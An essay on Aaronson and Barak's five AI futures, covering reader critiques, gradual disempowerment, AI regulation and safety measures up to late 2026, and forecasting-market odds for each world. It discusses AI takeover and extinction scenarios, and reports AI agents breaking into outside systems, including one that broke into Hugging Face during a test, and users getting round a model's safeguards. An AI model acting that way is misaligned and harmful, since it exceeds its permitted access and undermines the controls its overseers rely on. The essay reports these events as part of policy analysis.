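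A commenter called AGI Rights said the typology lacks a world in which people treat AI systems as sentient and give them rights. The commenter expected this world to be quite different from today's but fairly predictable, and not necessarily Singularia. It isn't Futurama either, because in Futurama only a few fringe thinkers regard AI as sentient. If AIs count as people, a future could be good for humans and bad for a much larger number of AIs, so whether it is good overall depends on whose welfare is considered.

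### Are they only variants?

Neither Aaronson nor Barak responded to the futures that Christopher, MyName, Sid, Duarte and AGI Rights proposed. When Aaronson answered other proposals, he usually treated the new future as part of one of the five worlds. He called the world of cyborgs a subworld and the street-smart AI a variant of Paperclipalypse. He argued that distinguishing this variant from the standard version would require asking whether the AI would "regret" having destroyed the world, a question that might have no well-defined answer. He still found the idea interesting enough to mention in his next post, which describes an AI that destroys the world by mistake while trying to save it.

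Zakharevich replied that the two cases were very different for anyone trying to control the AI. An AI with harmless goals could still make a catastrophic mistake, so people would have to check its judgment as well as its goals.

Aaronson asked a reader called bystander to concede that the five worlds were all points on a continuum, with Paperclipalypse as the extreme form of AI-Dystopia. Bystander agreed only that those two might look much alike to people without power, and argued that preventing each would require completely different actions.

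These replies suggest testing each addition by whether it calls for different precautions from the world it resembles. People lose little by treating it as a variant of that world if the precautions are the same, but if they differ, people who prepare only for the larger world may be unprepared for the variant. The test is relevant to Paleka's criticism that the scheme gives no guidance for action.

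By this test, Automatic-Dystopia is mostly a variant of AI-Dystopia. If a country prevents anyone from controlling an automated police force, no dictator can leave one behind when he dies. The loop of companies is a little different, because a law requiring every company to have human owners at the top of the chain would break the loop but wouldn't stop a tiny elite from owning everything.

Treating Suffocalypse as a variant of Paperclipalypse loses more, because the two fears could lead people to different choices. People who fear only extinction might switch on an AI that partly shares their values if the alternative were a rival's AI that didn't care about people at all. People who fear Suffocalypse might consider the first AI more dangerous. If that danger is real, partial success at alignment could be worse than none. But Christopher did not show that an AI with some concern for people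 was likely to torment them, and it might well treat them tolerably.

Bystander also mentioned in passing a virus that might spread through humankind with the help of some AI tool. Suppose a small group uses AI to create such a virus and kills nearly everyone. Civilization does not recognizably continue, and the result is not good, so the flowchart again leads to Paperclipalypse. Yet the AI in this case is a tool that does what its users want, not a superintelligence with goals of its own. Researchers could prevent AIs from ever turning against their users without making this attack any less likely. To guard against it, developers would instead have to make AI refuse such requests, and governments would have to restrict dangerous materials and prepare to contain outbreaks.

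This omission is more serious than the others so far because people could carry out such an attack without superintelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) says that two scenarios dominate current discussions of AI risk, a sudden takeover by misaligned AI and deliberate misuse, including new biological weapons. Aaronson and Barak do consider people who use AI for harm, but mainly within Futurama, where civilization survives the misuse.

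### Mowshowitz's objections

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, discussed the five worlds in May 2023. He would have merged some of them and split another.

Mowshowitz thought that even if AI never became much better than GPT-4, people would build enough on top of it to cause a change as large as the industrial revolution. Aaronson and Barak would call that Futurama, but he called it a fizzle, and would still have done so if progress had continued a little further, to models worthy of a name like GPT-6. If AI kept improving beyond that, he did not believe civilization could recognizably continue for long. He therefore saw both worlds in which it does continue, Futurama and AI-Dystopia, as kinds of fizzle, and thought people's choices would determine which they got. He thought Futurama was a good name for the better one, since the show's year 3000 has robots and space travel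 but is otherwise just like 2000.

Mowshowitz was happy that the scheme had no world in which AI keeps advancing and humans stay in control. He thought people often imagined such a future without good reason to think it possible. He also doubted that things could turn out vaguely all right. He argued that most ways AIs might arrange the available matter would leave no room for us, and that people imagine being kept as pets or in a planetary museum mainly because they want a story in which things might be fine. If he is right, most of the readers' additions are too unlikely to belong on the list. But he treats the AIs' choices as more or less a random draw from all possible ones, an assumption Aaronson had questioned in his exchange with lewikee.

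Mowshowitz wanted to divide Paperclipalypse in two. In "The Void", nothing that people might value is left. In "Codeville", AIs wipe out humanity but then do something we might value, such as creating new beings with rich lives. As Mowshowitz understood Robin Hanson, Codevilles are the good futures that people can actually choose, and The Void differs little from a Futurama stuck on one planet. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that people had a right and a duty to oppose their replacement by whatever programs were best at acquiring computing power, even if the last humans kept their property and lived to old age. He thought a few Codevilles might still be good enough to accept. The division changes few precautions for someone who wants to prevent both outcomes, but on Hanson's view it would be important to make sure that humanity's successors led worthwhile lives.

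Mowshowitz had mixed feelings even about Singularia, which reminded him of the Culture in Iain Banks's novels. He worried that people in Singularia would have no control over events and nothing to strive for, though he would still have accepted it.

### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues published a much fuller account of how people might cease to matter. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or any AI conspiring to seize power. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems need human labor and thought to work, and AI could remove that need.

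In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labor and about 70% is consumer spending, so companies mostly produce what working people want to buy. If AI did the work, much of that money would no longer reach them. Companies would also leave more and more decisions to AI, because any that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind. People might not see early signs of trouble in their wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages first grow and then collapse before automation is complete. People might at first be richer than ever while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Later, AI systems could outbid them for land and energy.

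Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Ideas that AI systems create and pass to one another would not have this limit. Kulveit and colleagues see a mostly harmless early example in Sydney, the unwanted personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted its conversations online, and these became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behavior even in models from other companies.

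States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil revenue can already be less responsive to their citizens, and the same might be true of a government that was funded by taxes on AI profits and had automated police.

People might hope to use one of these systems to repair another. If AI took most jobs, for instance, the state could tax AI profits and share out the money, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* compares this kind of hope to a shell game. Each remedy sounds reasonable on its own, but the system meant to provide it is also losing its need for people.

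MyName's Autocapitalism resembles one part of this process. Kulveit and colleagues cite earlier work by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell on a "production web", in which automated companies prefer to trade with one another until they have no incentive to protect human well-being. Humanity could begin in Futurama and end up extinct with no clear moment when it moved from one of the five worlds to another.

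*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a more detailed version of Aaronson's usual reply. It treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at misaligned AI and the concentration of power, rather than as an important risk of its own. It argues that if nobody earns wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies might drive their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax it at over 50%. People with money would still determine which cultural products succeeded. It is also hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power if truthful, superintelligent assistants were warning them about it. The critique's rough guess is that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or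 a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also suggests leaving most work on the problem for later, because a gradual process would give people time to understand it and respond.

The argument about ownership is strong because Kulveit and colleagues say little about how AIs would come to own most of the wealth. But they note that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong initial position, so owning capital at the start may not be enough. The argument that a small number of leaders will manage competitive pressure with AI's help is weaker. An AI could faithfully follow a company's instructions while competition pushed the company to do things that nobody wanted. Good advice would help the company's head see the problem, but he could not safely stop unless his rivals did too.

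Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for showing society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In them, feedback always makes things worse, whereas in history people have also resisted new technologies and changed their course. Beliefs alone can have large effects, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička thinks some of the most serious disruption could similarly come from people expecting advanced AI, not only from AI itself. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it does not show that the opposition would win. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states predict and shut down unrest, so resistance might work only if it came early.

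The precautions against gradual disempowerment differ from those against the five worlds. Aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions would not be enough, and breaking up a monopoly would leave several smaller companies under the same pressure to automate. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major decisions AI makes, restricting what it may own, and taxing its revenue to subsidize human participation in important sectors. They also want AI delegates that can represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because countries that gave up its economic benefits might fall behind those that did not. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz welcomed their work but knew of no good solution.

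*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as a separate kind of risk. According to the paper, much of the work of managing it would be overseeing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's basic needs are met. Neither task would do much to stop a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone, so treating gradual disempowerment as a variant of Paperclipalypse would obscure much of what managing it requires. Treating it as a variant of AI-Dystopia would obscure less if *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is right that a few people would stay in control, because the main task would then be to stop them from accumulating so much power.

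## What would each world mean for regulation?

At the end of their post, Aaronson and Barak consider what regulation could achieve in each of the five worlds. In AI-Fizzle, regulation matters little because AI does limited good or harm regardless of the law.

In Futurama, regulation should ensure that AI does more good than harm and keep the world from becoming AI-Dystopia. Aaronson and Barak think that preventing AI-Dystopia requires antitrust law and rules that favor open science, so that power does not end up with a few companies or governments. They therefore want regulation to spread AI development more than restrict it, but they would accept some restrictions. AI might have to go through trials before mass use, somewhat as drugs do, since both can have complex effects. Governments would also try to keep the newest systems away from criminals and hostile nations, but most of the effort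 would go into defense, such as using AI to protect computers from hackers who use AI.

If people knew they were heading for Singularia, regulation would be unnecessary, except perhaps to speed up AI. But they probably could not know this in advance. Someone who thought Singularia was 80% likely and Paperclipalypse 20% likely would still want safety rules if the rules could help.

Aaronson and Barak doubt that ordinary regulation could prevent Paperclipalypse, though it might delay the end by a few years at most. If almost anyone with a few billion dollars will soon be able to build an AI that improves itself until it can destroy the world, without the exotic materials that a nuclear weapon requires, they see only one remedy. It is the one Yudkowsky advocates, a worldwide agreement, enforced by military power, to "shut it all down".

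### Treating AI like cryptography

Aaronson and Barak model regulation in Futurama on the regulation of cryptography. Honest people and criminals both use encryption, but they write that most academic experts, and in practice most democratic governments, think that keeping it from ordinary citizens would do more harm than good. For much of the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, but it dropped most of those limits around 2000.

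Aaronson and Barak make an exception for cases that resemble security exploits, which are methods of breaking into software. Researchers who find an exploit often tell the software's makers first and publish it only after the makers have fixed the problem. Developers might similarly delay or limit the release of some AI systems.

Anthropic did something very similar in April 2026 with a model called Mythos. According to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for the public and let only the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies test it. Mythos had reportedly found security holes in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades, so delaying its public release gave the makers of those systems time to fix the holes.

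In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department cited reports that users could get around the safeguards and used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to keep every foreign national from using the model. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the restrictions on Fable 5 and a Mythos model lasted from 12 to 30 June. The government had previously used export controls on encryption, another technology with both good and bad uses.

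This may be partly because the comparison with cryptography is weaker than it looks. Criminals can use encryption to hide a crime, but encryption can't break into a computer, and using it doesn't make other people's messages less safe. An AI that finds security holes can also break in through them. Giving everyone access could therefore do more harm with AI than it did with encryption, at least until defenders have caught up.

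### Is it rational to ignore Paperclipalypse?

Aaronson and Barak conclude that, however likely people think Paperclipalypse is, they might want to concentrate on the other scenarios "for methodological reasons alone". This is similar to triage, where a doctor with a single dose of medicine does not give it to a patient it cannot help, however ill that patient is.

Suppose a government can adopt only one of two policies. Policy A is antitrust law and open science, and policy B is an international limit on training the most powerful models. If the government does nothing, there is a 10% chance of extinction, a 30% chance of AI-Dystopia and a 60% chance of a good future. Extinction counts as a loss of 100 points compared with a good future, and AI-Dystopia as a loss of 20.

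Policy A prevents one in six of the dystopias, which reduces their chance from 30% to 25%. The expected gain is 5% of 20 points, or 1 point. If policy B prevents one extinction in 100, the chance of extinction falls from 10% to 9.9%, and the expected gain is 0.1 points. The government should then choose A, as Aaronson and Barak would advise. But if B prevents one extinction in five, the chance falls to 8%, and the expected gain is 2 points, twice the gain from A. The two policies are equally good if B prevents one extinction in ten.

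The argument is meant to hold however likely extinction is, so the table varies the probability of extinction and keeps the probabilities of the other futures in the same proportion to each other.

| Chance of extinction | Gain from A | Gain from B if it prevents 1 extinction in 100 | Gain from B if it prevents 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18.0 |

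When extinction is 90% likely, even the nearly useless version of B is better than A, because there is little chance of a dystopia to prevent. The likelihood of extinction is irrelevant only if B cannot change it at all. If B can change it slightly, the argument may persuade people who think extinction is unlikely, but it shouldn't persuade people who think it is nearly certain.

Aaronson and Barak name one policy that might work, the enforced worldwide halt, and presumably doubt that countries will agree to it. Suppose the halt would prevent 80% of extinctions and a campaign for it would raise the chance of an agreement by five percentage points, so that the campaign would prevent 4% of extinctions. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the campaign gains 0.4 percentage points, less than A gains. If the chance is 25%, the campaign gains 1 point and A gains about 0.8. The campaign is therefore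 worth considering even though it will probably fail.

A reader called dualmindblade accepted the argument and thought policy should concentrate on reaching Futurama instead of AI-Dystopia. But if he could have imposed a single policy, he would have chosen a worldwide pause in improving AI's capabilities, with governments closely monitoring large clusters of the processors used to train it. He did not expect this to happen. His proposal also casts some doubt on the premise that builders of dangerous AI won't need exotic materials, because governments can count advanced chips as long as training takes huge numbers of them.

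### What is a delay worth?

Another reader, Bruno, thought the post was too quick to dismiss a delay of a few years. He wrote that gaining those years would be "a gigantic win", as it would be for a patient with a terminal illness, and that children would have time to enjoy their childhood.

The numbers support him, since three more years for eight billion people would be 24 billion years of life, as much as saving 600 million people who each had 40 years left. Even if the chance of extinction is only 10%, the expected benefit equals saving 60 million such people. But in the other 90% of cases, the same policy might delay new medicines by three years, and some people would die waiting for them. Bruno's comparison omits this harm because his patient already has the diagnosis.

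A delay would also lower the chance of extinction if researchers used the time to learn how to align a superintelligence. It would then be the kind of policy that Aaronson and Barak think is missing.

### When openness is dangerous

Jisk, who had also defended Yudkowsky's view of AI goals, objected to the advice for Futurama. He believed that the world was heading for Singularia or Paperclipalypse, and that antitrust law and open science would then be close to the worst possible policies. They would keep several companies or governments almost level, and each would rush to get ahead, so the first system to reach each new level of ability would barely have been checked for bugs or deception. Jisk thought this race had already begun, with Microsoft pushing OpenAI to compete with Google.

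In the worked example, Jisk's objection means that policy A also affects the chance of extinction. If it raises that chance from 10% to 11%, it loses 1 point, which cancels its whole benefit. The most serious problem with concentrating on the other worlds is that policies meant for them may make Paperclipalypse more likely. Even someone who can do nothing to prevent Paperclipalypse has to consider this risk.

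Aaronson agreed that different beliefs about AI can justify opposite policies, and that openness was the clearest example. People who want to prevent AI-Dystopia ask for more openness, while people who want to prevent Paperclipalypse ask for less. Since experts did not agree on which worlds were plausible, he wanted governments to regulate slowly and cautiously, gaining knowledge and avoiding immediate harms for the time being. This would not have reassured Jisk, because he was proposing to slow regulation rather than AI development, and the companies that concerned Jisk would keep racing while governments learned.

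The two aims may be easier to reconcile than Jisk thought. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Senator Adam Schiff described much the same race in October 2026. He said that without common safeguards, companies that put safety first risk falling behind. He wanted the federal government to set rules for all of them, which would not require leaving AI to a monopoly. Open publication is harder to reconcile with Jisk's worry, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

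Readers also disagreed about whether AI-Fizzle would need strong regulation. Eduardo Uchoa thought it would not, provided that the technology itself had stalled, but he considered it reckless to count on this and naive to expect Futurama without strong regulation. Tyson, who already considered the AI of 2023 dangerous, disagreed. He argued that people could probably never prove a fizzle was permanent, so they would still need the rules meant to prevent AI-Dystopia and Paperclipalypse. If he was right about existing AI, people need some rules in any world. His argument about proof is weaker, since most people would reasonably relax some of the more burdensome precautions after 20 years without progress.

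Barak doubted that any of these arguments would decide what governments did. He expected politicians to speed AI up where it made their economies more competitive and to stop it where it threatened jobs or powerful interests. He thought discrimination and disinformation would matter less to them, and everything else much less still.

### What governments did by late 2026

For a while, US policy went largely as Barak had predicted. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. The administration argued that this was necessary to compete, particularly with China (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

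Then fears of cyberattacks, which Barak had not mentioned, changed the government's priorities. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements and renegotiated them, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware. In June, Trump signed an order asking companies to submit advanced models for review 30 days before release. The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

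Such reviews resemble Aaronson and Barak's drug trials, but a drug company knows what its trial has to show. The White House finalized its testing framework in August and had still not published it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. A White House official in effect denied this, telling CNBC that the government did not approve releases and that testing was voluntary, according to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*. After the order against Fable 5, however, companies had reason to question how voluntary the testing was.

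The framework also exempts open-source models, according to an Axios report cited in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). The exemption leaves open science alone, as Aaronson and Barak would want in Futurama, but it covers the models that developers cannot withdraw if testing comes too late.

Several bills would require testing. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal evaluation of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes as deliberately high. Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to drug regulation, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rival proposals, which would also let the government block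 dangerous models.

Anthropic has drafted a bill that sets a much higher bar for intervention. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could stop a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls, and a federal judge would make the decision. This is more like a power to recall a drug that poses an imminent danger than a requirement to test it before sale.

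The European Union's AI Act also relies more on recalling models than on requiring trials before release. Developers do not need the European Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model. As adopted in 2024, the Act gives the Commission power from August 2026 to evaluate these models, have risky ones withdrawn from the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

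California, New York and Illinois have their own safety laws for the most advanced models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bring these rules into federal law. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill as introduced would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organizations review their work. These duties restrict AI less than drug-style approval would. They are closest to what Aaronson said in the comments that he wanted, since they produce knowledge useful in any of the worlds.

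Almost none of these measures keeps AI's power from concentrating in a few hands, which Aaronson and Barak considered the most important goal in Futurama. Approval systems could even make this goal harder to achieve, because large companies can afford them more easily than small ones.

### Promises and pauses

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Its four layers of control include internal monitoring, a team to check that the monitoring works, and an external auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* adds that the companies do not have to publish the audits.

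On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) notes that the controls are partly meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Such controls resemble the "operating envelope" of Futurama, but the accord has no more legal force than AI-Fizzle would require.

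Companies also stopped some work themselves after their AI agents broke into outside systems. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses are more like a drug company stopping a trial when patients fall ill than like the worldwide halt, since each company intended to continue once it had dealt with the problem. If Paperclipalypse were close, a pause by one company would help little unless its rivals stopped too.

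### Between ordinary rules and a halt

Aaronson and Barak's advice includes ordinary regulation and a halt enforced by armies, but nothing in between. By late 2026, much of the debate was about a middle option, which its supporters call pacing. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter urging governments to pace AI development deliberately. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Trump dismissed such calls as "negative forces".

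Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, answered the employees' letter with a plan for how pacing could work. Governments would first specify when automated AI research becomes likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, it would have incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, and for now they recommend only preparations that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely. This is a sensible response to Aaronson's problem that experts cannot agree on which world is coming, because people can adopt such measures without settling that question.

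The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill with supporters in both parties, would make pacing compulsory. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three they compare. It would let CAISI limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or what companies put into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. In Aaronson and Barak's terms, the bill targets the recursive self-improvement that leads to the transformed worlds, but it uses ordinary law in a single country. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, a long time if ordinary regulation can gain no more than a few years.

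Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a powerful system after an incident. Lawmakers introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill apparently would not have covered it. An AI might also become dangerous before its release in the standard version of Paperclipalypse.

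Both bills face the objection that other countries would keep developing AI. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said in October that there was "no magical kill switch" that would stop America's adversaries if it slowed down. The same doubt led Aaronson and Barak to call ordinary regulation futile under Paperclipalypse. The objection is strong against a long halt by one country, but weaker against a short slowdown by a country that is ahead, which could use part of its lead to work on safety.

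Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which makes a federal AI law more likely, though Trump can still veto it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Barak may still be right about what drives regulation, since much of the anger at data centers is about electricity bills.

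## How has the scheme been used, and what odds do forecasters give each world?

Readers of Aaronson and Barak's post were the first to use the five names, and they used them to say what they expected. One thought AI-Fizzle most likely and Futurama second, but considered Paperclipalypse likelier than Singularia if AI ever went far beyond human intelligence. Another chose Futurama because machine learning was already changing the world, although he saw no path from language models to "true AI". Freddie deBoer thought people wanted to escape ordinary life so badly that they convinced themselves that utopia or apocalypse was coming. He wrote that by far the likeliest future was the same disappointing world in which everyone feels tired all the time. Barak asked him whether that meant he believed in AI-Fizzle.

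The scheme also received a little attention outside the blog. New Scientist ran an article on five scenarios for AI, and Gödel's Lost Letter, a blog about complexity theory, discussed the worlds. Aaronson has since returned to the flowchart. Users of two forecasting sites have given odds for each world.

### What Aaronson and Barak have said since

In his February 2024 essay, Aaronson described three possibilities, instead of five, before presenting the flowchart. One was doom, which terrified many of his friends. Some were more than 90% confident of it, and few gave it less than a 10% chance. Another was that language models would fizzle, as AI winters had followed earlier bursts of enthusiasm. The models would keep improving without seeming different in kind from GPT-4, and nobody would turn them into stable agents that pursue goals in the real world.

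The remaining possibility was the future in which AI far surpasses people but never threatens them. Aaronson suggested this could happen because AIs trained in the current way might not tend to become threats, or because people might have learned by then how to prevent it.

This version replaces the flowchart's most awkward question, whether civilization recognizably continues, with the question of whether AI turns against people. But it puts Singularia and the more extreme forms of Futurama and AI-Dystopia under one heading. Aaronson acknowledged this when he wrote that the changes might be incredibly good, incredibly bad, or both, depending on who you ask.

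In 2023 Aaronson had worried that a shortage of training data could make AI fizzle. In the essay he expected computing power to grow by at least a few more factors of ten before energy costs became prohibitive, and data to grow by a few more before companies ran out of public internet. He thought better algorithms would probably make the effective increase larger. He also claimed that, given enough examples of play, AI built on current methods would match or beat the best humans within years at any contest with objective rules. He excluded contests designed to tell humans from machines. He had bet a friend, Ernie Davis, $100 that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2026. Even if his claim is right, AI could still disappoint people, because much of the work that people pay for has no objective score.

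A student group at MIT later asked Aaronson for an optimistic vision of the future. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, he replied that such visions were not really his "shtick". His basic hope was that humanity would survive climate change, nuclear weapons and authoritarian rulers long enough to meet the next crisis. He thought his friends were probably right to be terrified of where AI might lead in 5, 10 or 20 years, since superintelligences might treat humans as humans treated the dodo.

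But he also thought that some of the possible outcomes were extremely good. For millennia people have prayed for health, long life, freedom and justice, which have been slow to come. A superintelligence aligned with human values would be a God who answered those prayers, because people had created it to do so. It would meet everyone's material needs, leaving them time for family, friends, hobbies and art. People would not be free to harm one another, restrict one another's freedom, or build a bad AI that could overthrow the good one.

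This is a more detailed version of Singularia, in which the AI is kind because people succeeded in making it so. The 2023 post described several AIs, while the talk describes a single AI that keeps rivals from arising. That makes the arrangement stable, but because nobody can overthrow the AI, nobody can correct it if its makers misjudged what people value. People would also lose much of their ability to refuse orders, as in AI-Dystopia, and would have to trust that they no longer needed that ability.

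Aaronson was more concerned that nobody would need people to build, defend or advance civilization, or need him or his students to discover scientific truths. He answered that most people already find meaning in family, community, music and food, so perhaps the rest of us "should just get over ourselves". This might not be the best future imaginable, but he would accept it "in a heartbeat given the realistic alternatives".

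Barak argued against Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025 that progress will be continuous. If he is right, there may be no year in which a continuing world clearly becomes a transformed one, which would make bets with a fixed date hard to settle.

### The questions and the odds

Soon after the post appeared, a reader asked whether the five worlds now needed a prediction market on Manifold. Another reader, Dan S, then made a more serious offer on behalf of Metaculus, a site where people publish probabilities and are scored for accuracy. Metaculus users would forecast the votes of a small group with an odd number of members, such as Aaronson, Barak and the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz. The group would vote either at a set date for the world that had come about, or at several dates for the world that looked most likely.

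Barak admired Dan's optimism but wrote that he did not have high hopes for Metaculus' survival if civilization did not continue in a recognizable form. Aaronson said he would probably decline.

Unfortunately, nothing came of the second version. If the three had voted every year, forecasters would have had a result within 12 months, and changes in the forecasts would have shown how much each new AI system altered people's expectations. The question would have measured only three people's opinions, but two of the three had written the definitions.

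Metaculus opened the question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* on 22 January 2024 and plans to settle it on 1 January 2050. Manifold has two markets on the same five worlds, *Which AI future will we get?* and *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, and both run until 2150. Roughly speaking, a trader who thinks a world is underpriced at 36% can pay 36 mana, the site's play money, and receive 100 if that world comes about.

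| Question and date | People | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 230 | 11.8% | 27.1% | 24.7% | 20% | 16.5% |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | 245 | – | 29.9% | 26.3% | 18.3% | – |
| Manifold, April 2025 | 73 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 43% | 7% |
| Manifold, December 2025 | 77 | 10% | 36% | 9% | 38% | 7% |
| *Which AI future will we get?*, September 2024 | 44 | 5% | 18% | 31% | 23% | 22% |
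| *Which AI future will we get?*, January 2025 | 51 | 20% | 22% | 9% | 33% | 16% |
| *Which AI future will we get?*, probably early 2025 | 55 | 0.7% | 38% | 18% | 34% | 9% |
| *Which AI future will we get?*, May 2025 | 69 | 6% | 36% | 9% | 19% | 30% |

The odds marked "probably early 2025" come from a copy saved in August of that year. That copy shows fewer traders and less betting than the one from May, so its odds are almost certainly older. For August 2025, Metaculus listed only three worlds, which leaves 25.5% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together.

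Lewikee had worried that readers who saw five possibilities without probabilities would assume 20% for each. The Metaculus figures for July 2025 are not far from that, with no world much more than eight points away from 20%. The forecasters may have been that unsure, but combining the forecasts of confident people who disagree can also produce nearly even odds. For example, if five equal groups were each certain of a different world, the average would be 20% for each.

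Adding some of the worlds together shows where the three groups differ. The table below uses the latest complete figures for each question.

| Question | AI fizzles | Continuing worlds | Transformed worlds | Futurama or Singularia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 12% | 52% | 37% | 47% |
| Manifold, December 2025 | 10% | 45% | 45% | 74% |
| *Which AI future will we get?*, May 2025 | 6% | 45% | 49% | 55% |

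The groups roughly agree about how much AI will change the world. They disagree much more about whether the change will be good.

Some of the difference might come from the dates, because a century is long enough for one world to turn into another. SimonK, a reader of the original post, imagined a slow change in which AI gives secular people long, comfortable lives and they have few children. Religious groups that reject much of the technology keep having large families and outnumber everyone else after a few centuries. SimonK called the result, in some ways, a slow "Paperclipalypse" driven by humans. Someone judging this scenario in 2050 would probably call it Futurama.

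Different dates cannot explain the gap in the odds of extinction, though. Metaculus users gave Paperclipalypse 16.5% by 2050, while traders on the first Manifold market gave it 7% by 2150. The odds for 2150 should be at least as high, because if AI has wiped out humanity by 2050, humanity will still be extinct in 2150. Either the two groups disagree about the risk or the traders had other reasons to keep the price low.

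A few traders explained their bets. One argued that Futurama was overpriced because it would require everyone to stop pushing towards superintelligence. He thought AI-Dystopia was the most stable future with moderately capable AI, since a dictatorship could have an AI rule it forever. But he considered Singularia the most likely world because imperfect alignment might be good enough. He also thought AI-Fizzle was underrated because companies and nations might race to build superintelligence until one of them realized it would lose and started a nuclear war.

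### What moves the odds

These play-money markets have had very little trading. Between January 2025 and the copy with 55 traders, people traded only about 350 mana on *Which AI future will we get?*, while AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7% and Futurama rose from 22% to 38%. Manifold gives every new user 1,000 mana, so one person with a free account could have caused the whole change, which makes it weak evidence of any event in AI research.

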